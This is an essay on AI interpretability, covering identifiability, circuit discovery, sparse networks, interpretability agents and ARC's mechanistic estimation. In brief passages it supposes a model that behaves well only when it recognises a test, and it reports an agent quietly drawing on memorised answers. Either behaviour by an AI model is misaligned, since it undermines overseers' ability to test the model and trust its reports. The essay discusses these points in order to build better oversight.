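Small neural networks, like programs, can be readable models. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, found that networks with only one to four units often predict choices better than classical models do. With so few units, researchers can examine everything the network keeps in memory. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026), psychological theory guides the model's structure, and neural networks learn the parts that theory leaves open.

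Researchers have also tried to get readable descriptions from neural activity itself. Ba and colleagues developed a method that rewrites a neuron's activity as a sum of brief responses to events, each with its own time and strength. It separated the value and salience signals that dopamine neurons mix. A person usually has to label such parts, and Ba himself asks whether they are the true ones.

### Centaur

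Centaur is an ambitious attempt to predict human behaviour with a single model, so it is a good test of whether prediction amounts to explanation. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained a language model on written records of psychology experiments. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) report in *Not Even Wrong* that the records covered over 10 million decisions by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and that Centaur predicted people's choices better than every specialised model it was compared with. Binz and colleagues first presented Centaur as a unified model of human cognition but, according to Orr and colleagues, toned down this claim for publication in 2025.

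Psychologists have long wanted a unified theory that explains how the same processes of memory, attention and learning produce behaviour in many tasks. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur leads away from this goal, towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur can predict that someone will switch keys, but its prediction doesn't identify the process that made them switch.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) compares Centaur with Llama Maverick, a general-purpose language model without Centaur's extra training. Llama Maverick predicted people's choices almost as well as Centaur. The difference wasn't statistically significant, though this doesn't prove that the two are equally good. The result makes it harder to argue that Centaur's accuracy comes from having learned how people think. A model trained on enormous amounts of human writing may already be good at continuing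 a record of human choices.

The same paper discusses a two-step task like the one given to rats, in which a choice leads to one of several intermediate states, and the reward depends on that state. Psychologists use this task to distinguish planning ahead from repeating whatever was rewarded last time. The paper argues that predicting people's choices in the task doesn't show that Centaur chooses the way people do.

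These criticisms are good reasons not to call Centaur an explanation, but it could still help researchers find one. When a network predicts choices much better than a readable theory does, the choices must contain regularities that the theory misses. Kasenberg and colleagues gave this as a reason to look for better theories of learning. Centaur could provide the same sort of benchmark for many more tasks.

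### Predicting what happens when cells are silenced

Researchers could use interventions to test whether a short theory explains more than an accurate network does. The monkey task is well suited to this. The experimenters sometimes replaced one of the three pictures with a new one, and monkeys are drawn to new pictures. In earlier models, this attraction came from a bonus added to the reward that a monkey expects from a new picture. Most of the programs that the search found instead tracked novelty and expected reward separately.

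Researchers could look for cells whose activity tracks the programs' novelty value, then silence them during the task. If the programs are right, the monkeys should lose interest in new pictures but still learn normally from rewards. If novelty and reward share one system, they should also learn less well from rewards. A neural network trained only on the monkeys' choices doesn't predict what silencing the cells would do, because no part of it corresponds to those cells.

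A similar test would work for vision. One group would use AI to extract a short theory from a twin, and another would write a rival theory that proposes a different mechanism but scores equally well. Before the experiment, each group would predict the responses to pictures designed to make the theories disagree, and the effect of silencing particular cells. If a theory of a page or two predicted both correctly, the twin would have led to an explanation. If only theories nearly as long as the twin did well, the sceptics would have a strong case that the visual cortex has no short explanation.

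## Is there one correct explanation, and can it be found?

Researchers can use an experiment to choose between two theories of the visual cortex only if the theories make different predictions about something measurable. *Identifiability* is the question of whether the available evidence supports one explanation over all others. If several explanations fit the evidence equally well, an AI system can't find the right one by searching the same evidence faster. Even when the evidence does favor one explanation, the system still has to find it among an enormous number of candidates.

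### Two networks with the same answers

One of the small exclusive-or networks counts the inputs that are on. The other compares the two inputs by computing h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and it outputs h₁ + h₂.

| x₁, x₂ | Output of both networks | h₁, h₂ in the counting network | h₁, h₂ in the comparing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
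| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both networks give these same outputs, but their hidden neurons differ. In the counting network, the hidden neurons are in the same state for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so they don't show which input was on. In the comparing network they do, but they are in the same state for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Switching off h₂ also distinguishes the networks, because the counting network then fails only on (1, 1) and the comparing network fails only on (0, 1).

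Some differences between explanations don't matter. We could double h₁ in the comparing network and halve its effect on the output. The numbers that describe h₁ would change but the mechanism wouldn't, just as a road doesn't get longer when we measure it in kilometres instead of miles.

Other differences do matter, and looking inside the network may not settle them. In the comparing network, h₁ is 1 when only x₁ is on, h₂ is 1 when only x₂ is on, and the output is their sum. Because h₁ and h₂ are never both 1, we would get the same output by taking the larger of the two, checking whether at least one is on, or checking whether exactly one is on. We can separate these descriptions by forcing both neurons to 1, which makes the network output 2, a result that fits only addition. But no input puts the network in that state, so all four descriptions fit equally well for someone who only wants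 to describe what the network does in normal use.

### How many explanations pass the tests

Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on simple logical functions and applied two strategies that interpretability researchers use. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts do. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for activations that match its intermediate steps.

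Both strategies produced many explanations that passed the usual tests. Several circuits in the same network could reproduce its behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations, as the output of the comparing network does. Several algorithms could also match the same network, and one algorithm could match it in several places.

In one respect, such small networks make the problem look worse than it is, because a logical function of two inputs has only four cases to test. An explanation of a language model has to fit a huge variety of sentences, which rules out more candidates. But a language model also has far more parts, and therefore more candidate explanations, and nobody can list them all to see how many fit.

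Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. A pragmatist could accept any explanation that predicts what the network will do and shows how to change it. This is reasonable if the surviving explanations agree on the cases that matter. The counting and comparing networks agree on all four ordinary inputs but not on (0.5, 0.5). Auditors worry most about unfamiliar inputs, where explanations that otherwise agree are likely to differ.

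### When the translation does the work

To match a network with an algorithm, researchers have to translate between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a flexible enough translation can make almost any algorithm fit almost any network.

In one of their tasks, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and has to complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The test works as follows:

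1. The researchers choose an algorithm with an intermediate step. Here, the step records whether the giver was named first or second, and the algorithm then picks the other person.
2. They train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. A few of these numbers are supposed to hold the record.
3. They run the model on one sentence, replace those few numbers with the ones from another sentence, translate the list back into activations and let the model finish.
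4. They check whether the model gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

For example, if the swapped record comes from a sentence in which the first person named is the giver, the model should now answer "Kristi". The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

When the alignment map was a small neural network, the score reached 100% even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a different task, which asks whether two pairs of inputs are alike in the same way, the score for a small network with random weights was above 80%.

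Sutter and colleagues also prove a general result. Any algorithm for a task can be an explanation of any network that performs the task, by the standard of this test, if five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be endless, as the list of possible sentences is.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so each layer keeps all the information about the input.
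- For every possible answer, each layer has some set of activations that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

If a layer keeps all the information about the input, a powerful enough map can compute any step of any algorithm from that layer. The map can then set the activations to values that make the network output the algorithm's answer. The network therefore passes the test for implementing the algorithm, even though the map is carrying it out.

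Neither exclusive-or network satisfies the assumption about information, because each has one hidden state that two different inputs share. If someone claimed that the counting network's hidden neurons record whether x₁ is on, the claim would fail under any map, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) leave those neurons in the same state. Sutter and colleagues argue that large language models come close to keeping all the information, so claims about them can rarely be refuted this way.

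One reply is to allow only linear maps, which can combine activations in fixed proportions but can't do much computing. In the largest model tested, with 410 million weights, the score for linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training. This suggests that linear maps reveal more about the model. But there is evidence that networks store some information in nonlinear ways, which linear maps would miss. Sutter and colleagues also found that the scores for linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may do some of the computing itself.

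I think another reply is more convincing: test the map on new material. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples. When the researchers trained a map on some names and tested it on others, it scored low. A map that had found a real record of who was giving should have worked for the new names too. Researchers could also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network, since a high score there would show that the test was too easy.

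The same risk applies to AI explainers. An activation oracle is a whole language model, so it can compute far more than the maps in this study. If its output describes a model as having computed the answer, Juana, the model's activations might contain only the names and word order, and the oracle might have computed the answer from them.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

Even when the evidence is enough to identify a best explanation, finding it can take too long. Suppose researchers want the smallest set of components that produces some behaviour by itself. With 40 components, there are 2⁴⁰ possible subsets, or about 10¹². A computer that tested a million subsets per second would need about 13 days to test them all. With 80 components, it would need about 38 billion years.

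Algorithms such as ACDC avoid this by testing one component or connection at a time, but they can miss small circuits. Suppose we want the smallest set of hidden neurons in the counting network that gives the right output, 0, when both inputs are on. Removing h₁ changes the output to −2, and removing h₂ changes it to 2, so both neurons seem necessary. But removing both gives 0, which is correct. The smallest circuit for this input therefore has no hidden neurons, and a search that removes one neuron at a time never finds it. The smallest circuit also isn't always the most informative, since this one outputs 0 whatever the inputs are.

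In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) show that several versions of circuit discovery are *NP-hard*, including finding the smallest set of neurons that is enough to produce a given output and finding the smallest set whose removal changes it. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem without the time growing explosively with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Many of the problems remain hard even when researchers accept an answer that is only guaranteed to be close to the best.

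Some less ambitious questions are easy. Finding neurons that respond to one group of inputs and not to another takes little time, which fits AI's better progress with labelling. It is also easy to find a circuit containing at least one neuron that is necessary for it to work. Suppose a network of 40 neurons works, but fails when all of them are removed. If we remove the neurons one at a time, at least one removal must turn a working circuit into a failing one. We can find such a removal in about six tests by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range. But this shows only that one neuron is necessary in that circuit, and the others might be superfluous.

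Better data wouldn't remove the difficulty, because each of these proofs assumes that the investigator already has a complete description of the network. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) argue in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* that understanding circuits would remain computationally hard even if researchers overcame many of the other obstacles.

### Why hard problems sometimes have practical solutions

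Hardness proofs concern the worst cases, and real networks may not be among them. Training is a good example. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about networks with two hidden neurons and one output neuron, each either on or off. They proved that deciding whether any weights let such a network classify a given set of examples correctly is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) shows that training can be hard even if the number of values in each input is fixed. Yet companies routinely train networks with billions of weights, because real data are not designed to be difficult and they don't need the best possible weights.

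Circuit searches might succeed for similar reasons. Training could give networks a structure that makes their circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also show how to translate some of the problems into logic puzzles that existing programs, called SAT solvers, often solve quickly.

Researchers can test a trained network on new examples to see whether it is good enough. They can test a circuit in the same way to see whether it reproduces a behaviour, but even if it does, a smaller or quite different circuit might do so too. AI may become very good at guessing which circuits to test. That would help someone who needs a working explanation more than someone who needs proof that a model has no other way of producing a dangerous behaviour.

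### Many circuits for one rhythm

Biologists use the word *degeneracy* when differently built circuits produce the same behaviour. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder demonstrated this in 2004 with simulations of a circuit that drives part of a lobster's stomach. In the animal, a few types of neuron fire one after another in a steady rhythm. The researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model, varying the strengths of the synapses and the electrical properties of the cells. Roughly 450,000 versions produced a rhythm within the range seen in real lobsters, and very different circuits could produce nearly identical rhythms.

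A simulation can show only that such differences are possible. But later measurements in crabs showed that production of the channels that control a cell's electrical activity can differ several-fold between animals, even in the same identifiable cell.

Degeneracy makes it risky to average data from several animals. Suppose a circuit works when the strengths of two connections multiply to 4. One animal has strengths of 1 and 4, another has 4 and 1, and both circuits work. The average strengths are 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply to 6.25, so a model built from the averages fails even though every measurement was correct. Averaging over more animals wouldn't fix this. Researchers would need to measure both strengths in the same animal, or know how they vary together.

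This problem differs from the one Méloux and colleagues describe. An individual lobster has one set of strengths, which researchers could in principle measure. The lobster results show only that researchers can't infer that set from the animal's rhythm. Testing under unusual conditions can help, since circuits that behave alike at normal temperatures may fail in different ways when heated. Artificial networks can differ in the same way between training runs, but not between copies of one finished network.

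*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) uses "degenerate circuit" to mean a subset of neurons within a single brain that can produce the whole circuit's behaviour when the rest are silent. Finding the smallest such subset is another problem that no known method solves quickly in every case, even with a full description of the circuit. Its difficulty class, PSPACE, includes all the problems whose solutions are easy to check and probably harder ones too.

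### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience's methods on a system that was already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor with about 3,500 transistors that ran early home computers and games consoles. They knew its complete wiring and could record every transistor at every moment. They used three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its "behaviour".

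The methods found plenty of structure, but the results were poor guides to how the chip works. The last column of the table lists a possible correction for each one.

| Method | What it seemed to show | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | Some transistors were needed for only one game | Testing many more programs |
| Compare transistor activity with screen brightness | Some transistors were tuned to brightness | Changing those transistors' activity and checking the effect |
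| Average the activity of whole regions | Patterns resembling those in brain recordings | Returning to the individual transistors |
| Look for the main patterns in all the activity | Signals related to the clock and to reading and writing memory | A hypothesis about what the signals are for |

More data would fix the problem with the transistor-removal experiment. A transistor that only *Donkey Kong* seems to need may do a general job that the other two games happen not to use, and testing a wider range of programs would reveal this. More recording would do little to improve the other results, because Jonas and Kording already had a complete record. Even so, the methods didn't recover the chip's organisation, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form larger parts such as adders and memory registers, and these parts carry out instructions.

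An AI system could help with this by proposing what a group of transistors does and then testing the proposal. If it suspected that a group adds two binary digits and a carried digit, it could set those three inputs to all eight combinations and check the results. If all eight were right, it could look for other groups with the same wiring. This works well for a processor because engineers know the standard parts that processors contain. Neuroscientists have no comparable list of parts for brains. A fair test of the AI system would need an unfamiliar chip, since the design of the 6502 is public and descriptions of it may be in the system's training data.

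Grace Lindsay, whose team found object-selective neurons that played no part in recognising objects, thinks artificial networks are better test subjects than processors because they share more properties with brains. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022), she proposes applying each method to a trained network, using the result to form a hypothesis, and testing that hypothesis in a new experiment. She writes that "the recording technology was never the only bottleneck", and because researchers have complete access to an artificial network, they cannot blame a failed explanation on missing recordings.

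She also sees an advantage in not knowing how the network works. Researchers who already know the answer may credit a method with leading them to it when their own knowledge did. Tests on known systems are still useful because they can expose a wrong explanation that nobody would otherwise question. The two kinds of test reveal different mistakes, so researchers should use both to evaluate a new AI explainer.

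### Training networks to be simpler

If existing networks are too hard to explain, researchers can instead try to train ones that are easier. OpenAI researchers tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). They trained small language models on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each part of the network after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections, which made the network less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

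The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to end text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed it well enough, holding everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or *dense*, models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

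The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Another circuit predicts whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers realised that this method should fail on long lists. For example, two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a cut-off of 0.15 would separate them. But two opening brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is below the cut-off, so the circuit would predict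 one closing bracket. The model did make this mistake on long lists, and it made the opposite mistake when the researchers put extra opening brackets in a comment before the list.

These predictions are strong evidence for the explanation because they concern inputs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit. Long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models may use a similar method. But the researchers interpreted only three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple, and three easy examples are too few to judge a whole network. Each circuit took about a day of a researcher's work.

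### What simplicity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Among models of the same total size, the sparser ones were easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models to ever match the efficiency of dense ones, so this method is unlikely to produce an interpretable version of the most capable models.

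The small models weren't fully interpretable either, because in more complex tasks some concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other jobs. The researchers acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture, which is close to Lillicrap and Kording's view. They also expect circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people will need AI to make sense of them. Sparse circuits might give that AI better parts to work with.

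Later work gives some support to that hope. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks at single weights instead of neurons or circuits, and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. One of the models it tested was a sparse coding model from OpenAI's project. But as with labels for neurons, even if every weight had an explanation, researchers would still have to find out what the weights do together.

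A sparse model also can't simply stand in for a dense one, because the two could behave alike but work differently, as the counting and comparing networks do. Gao and colleagues tried to address this by training a sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other mark. A similar experiment on predicting a colon had a weaker effect.

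They suggest building such a sparse model for a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, instead of for everything a dense model does. This would require fewer resources, but the bridges would have to pass the same checks as an alignment map, including tests on new material and a comparison with an untrained model. The researchers could also use the sparse model's circuit to predict an unfamiliar situation in which the dense model will fail, as they did with long lists. A correct prediction would be good evidence that the two models share a mechanism, at least for that behaviour.

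## Can people check an explanation written by an AI?

Explaining each circuit in OpenAI's sparse models took a researcher about a day, so colleagues had time to read the result and look for mistakes. AI systems can write explanations much faster than people can read them. If an AI explained each of the 1.6 million neurons in Qwen3-32B, a person who spent ten minutes checking each explanation would need more than 130 working years. A false explanation can also be as clear and plausible as a true one, so reading it isn't a reliable check. People need checks that don't rely on the AI that wrote the explanation, because it may be unreliable or even misleading.

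The main checks, from weakest to strongest, are agreement with human experts, tests on circuits whose workings are known, predictions about new cases, interventions, and proof. The first two measure how good an explainer usually is, while the other three test the particular explanation that someone wants to rely on. Proof has so far worked only on very small networks.

### Agreement with human experts

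An obvious way to test an AI researcher is to have it repeat work that people have already published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, from March 2026, describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 and tests it in this way. The agent receives a task, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It also gets 20 example prompts and a list of the components that people have identified as the circuit. It studies one component at a time, in rounds:

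1. It reads the results of its latest experiments.
2. It writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
3. It chooses the next experiments and gives its reasons. It can look at which words an attention head attends to, translate activations from the middle of the network into guesses about the next word, or patch in an activation from another prompt.

The agent needed 4.5 rounds per component on average. When it had described every component, Claude grouped those with similar jobs.

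The team compared the agent's results with published explanations of six circuits. GPT-5 judged them by matching each of the agent's descriptions to one of the human descriptions for the same circuit. The agent's descriptions agreed fairly well with the human ones, though usually not fully. On closer inspection, the team found the scores less informative than they had seemed.

The experts can be wrong. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so the team checked 150 ordinary texts. The previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that repeated the published description would have scored better than one that noticed the discrepancy.

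The scores also don't reflect how the agent reached its answer. The agent invented new prompts, such as "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", to see whether a head worked only in sentences about giving. A simpler version of the system, in which Claude received one fixed batch of results and answered immediately, scored about as well. Perhaps the extra experiments didn't help, or perhaps they led to better explanations that the comparison couldn't detect. The published analyses sort components into only two to seven groups, so a judge that chose groups at random would be right between 14% and 50% of the time.

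Claude had also seen some of the answers. When the team asked it directly about the Mary-and-John circuit, it listed the components and their functions from memory. It hadn't mentioned the published circuit during the experiments, and most of its explanations didn't use the published terms, so a reader would probably not have noticed that it remembered the circuit. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering it.

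To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the team mixed scrambled data into the experimental results. Accuracy hardly changed until more than about 70% of the mixture was scrambled, then fell substantially. Claude was therefore using the experiments to some extent. With less scrambled data, it may have been relying on memory or may still have been able to see the real pattern.

### Swapping parts instead of asking experts

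The team proposes a check that doesn't need a human answer. If two attention heads have the same function, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. One set of a head's weights determines which tokens it attends to, and another determines what it passes on. The team swapped each set separately and used the average change in the predictions as the distance between the heads.

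In a good grouping, each head should be close to the others in its group and far from the rest. If a is a head's average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, the head's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3 scores 0.67. Scores range from −1 to 1.

| Who made the groups | Average score, range over five circuits |
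|---|---|
| Random assignment | −0.28 to −0.18 |
| The agent | −0.13 to 0.07 |
| Claude with one fixed batch of results | −0.09 to 0.02 |
| Human experts | 0.02 to 0.21 |

The agent's groups were better than random ones but usually worse than the experts'. Even the experts' scores were low, so either their groups are loose or the measure misses some of what they saw. More importantly, the measure tests only the grouping. If someone swapped the descriptions of two perfect groups, both descriptions would be wrong and the score would stay the same. The team calls the method a proof of concept.

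### Circuits with known answers

Benchmarks like AgenticInterpBench avoid both disputed labels and memorised answers because researchers build the circuits from programs they wrote or chose. If they keep a new set of programs private, the AI explaining the circuits can't have been trained on it.

Circuits built from programs may be unusually tidy, and Gemini's lead on them didn't carry over to a natural circuit in Llama. A good score on these circuits is a reason to try an explainer on a real network, but it is weak evidence that any particular explanation is right.

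### Predictions and interventions

People can test an explanation by checking whether it correctly predicts new cases that its author couldn't prepare for. The predictions must also be better than those someone could make without the explanation, and the tools that read Gemma's activations did not meet this requirement.

Testing an explanation's predictions can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one input in a million, and the explanation leaves this out. If researchers test the explanation on 10,000 random inputs, there is a 99% chance that every prediction will be correct.

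Interventions are a stronger check because they can distinguish between explanations that predict the same outputs, as they did for the counting and comparing networks. But researchers usually test a circuit by holding the rest of the network at its average activation, as Gao and colleagues did with their sparse models. A circuit that passes this test works when the rest of the network behaves normally, but the rest of the network could still override it on an unusual input.

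### Explanations that a computer can check

A proof deals with this by assuming the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each transformer is meant to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and on average they are right for 99.92% of lists.

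Each network has one attention head, and the explanation is short. The head gives more attention to larger numbers, then copies the number it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of it.

A computer can prove the accuracy by trying all of the about 16.8 million possible lists, which requires no understanding. To shorten the proof, the researchers showed that a network that is right on certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers, must also be right on lists that mix them. They used the explanation to shorten it further. If the other numbers in a list are far enough below the largest, the proof assumes that they all interfere with the right answer as much as the worst of them, instead of checking each one.

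| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Check only simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use how attention works | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column estimates how many separate numbers one would still need to describe the network's behaviour, given what the proof assumes about its structure. Moving from the longest proof to the next cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The shortest proof saves much less additional work and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The network's true accuracy is the same in every row, but the guarantee falls because the shorter proofs rely on simplifications that aren't quite true of the network.

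Gross and colleagues also used proofs of the same kind to compare networks. Some proofs treated attention as depending only on the size of each number. These proofs tended to give higher guarantees for networks where this description was more accurate, so the guarantee can serve as a grade for the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how this could work for explanations from any source. A verifier program would take the network's weights and the explanation, and return the highest accuracy it could prove.

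Proofs are attractive for checking explanations written by AI because a false explanation leads to a weak guarantee, not a false one. Each proof has a general argument, which holds for any weights, and a long calculation on the weights of a particular network. People can read the argument and leave the calculation to a computer, so they don't have to trust whoever suggested the proof strategy.

### Where proof breaks down

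A proof that assumes the worst about a network's unexplained parts guarantees less as networks grow. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points, and ten unexplained parts each add or subtract 1 point. If they do so at random, the network is right about 95% of the time. But a proof has to allow for all ten subtracting at once, which would leave the right answer 5 points behind, so the proof can't guarantee anything.

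The same thing happened in the number-picking networks. When Gross and colleagues simplified several sets of weights separately and assumed the errors combined as badly as possible, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They suspect there is often no short, readable reason why small errors don't build up across layers. That would be a serious problem for checking explanations of a language model with dozens of layers.

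Proof also requires an exact statement of what to prove. "Outputs the largest of four numbers" is exact, but nobody has a definition of deceiving a user that is as precise. And a proof that a network behaves well doesn't always explain why. For example, testing the network on every possible list of four numbers gives the strongest guarantee but doesn't explain how the network finds the largest.

### Estimating behaviour without running the network

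One way around the worst-case problem is to assume that unexplained parts behave typically. In the example with ten parts, this means assuming that they act independently, which gives the estimate of about 95%. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, has built its research programme around such estimates. It wants to use explanations to predict how well a network performs from the network's weights, without running it on a sample of inputs and assuming that other inputs will be similar. ARC calls such a prediction a *mechanistic estimate*.

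Sampling a model's outputs is usually easier than estimating its behaviour mechanistically from its weights, but sampling is least reliable in the cases that worry safety researchers most. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass any number of tests. A mechanistic estimate could in principle reveal the bad behaviour before anyone had seen an example.

The simplest case is a single neuron that computes max(0, x), where x follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Calculus gives the neuron's average activation as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Someone who estimated that average from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

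*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended this to whole networks. (An MLP is a plain network of layers, without attention.) The method starts with the average of each input, how much each one varies and how they vary together. It then calculates the same quantities for each layer in turn, with corrections for departures from a bell curve. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling. Its advantage was greatest for rare outputs.

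But these networks had random weights, so they hadn't learned anything that needed explaining. The method also gets worse as networks get deeper. ARC and the competition site AIcrowd launched a contest in 2026 to improve it, again using networks with random weights. The contest page describes trained networks as the ultimate goal and as "remarkably hard".

### AlgZoo

*AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, shows how hard this is. The networks are small, with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

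| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Can ARC explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Only partly |

The smallest network gives each of the two positions a score and picks the position with the higher score. For inputs x₀ and x₁, the difference between the scores is always a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the relative sizes of a₀ and a₁ ensure the right answer. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,000, so the network can be wrong only when the inputs are almost identical. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

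The regions can be checked one by one only because there are six. In deeper networks the number grows exponentially, so ARC also measures how much information an explanation takes from the network without accounting for it. A yes-or-no fact that could have gone either way counts as one bit, and a match to one part in 2,000 counts as about 11. The explanation of the smallest network takes about 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the amount of selection that training did. A list of billions of regions would exceed that limit, but ARC thinks 40 bits is plausibly within it.

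In the network with 432 weights, ARC found that several neurons keep track of the largest number so far while leaving out one recent number, which is a sensible way to find the second-largest. ARC used the idea to build its own network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons instead of 16, and it was right 99% of the time. Most people would call that a good explanation of how to solve the task. But most of the 11 remaining neurons in the trained network have dense connections that ARC couldn't untangle, and it couldn't use what it knew to estimate the network's accuracy as well as sampling does. ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

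This strict standard helps explain why Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, was so unimpressed by the claim that 90% of neurons are interpretable. A developer can repair a fault without meeting that standard, but ruling out rare dangerous behaviour requires knowing what the other 10% can do.

### ARC's plan and its odds

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, describes the plan for large models. Software would watch a model during training and record each new piece of structure as it formed. An estimator would use these records to calculate how often the model would fail catastrophically, and developers would train the model to lower that rate. ARC wants to watch the training because cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly work out how it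 works from its code. If a trained network were like that, nobody could feasibly understand it by studying only the finished weights.

Little of this exists yet. ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic", and it does not fully understand any non-trivial example of learned structure. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, describes the programme as two bets. He thinks the first, that everything a network does has a good explanation, is very likely to be true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

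### Explanations that no person can read

Suppose the plan worked, and a program calculated from a model's weights that the model would give dangerous medical advice in one conversation in two million. The calculation might be too long for anyone to follow, and people could then reasonably disagree about whether anyone understood the model.

The case for calling this understanding is that the program works from the model's structure and can predict what will happen in situations nobody has observed, which is what scientists want from an explanation. A summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that ARC's approach could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, and that definition doesn't require a human reader. Mathematicians already accept some results of this kind. In 1976 a computer helped prove that four colours are enough for any map by checking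 far more cases than a person comfortably could.

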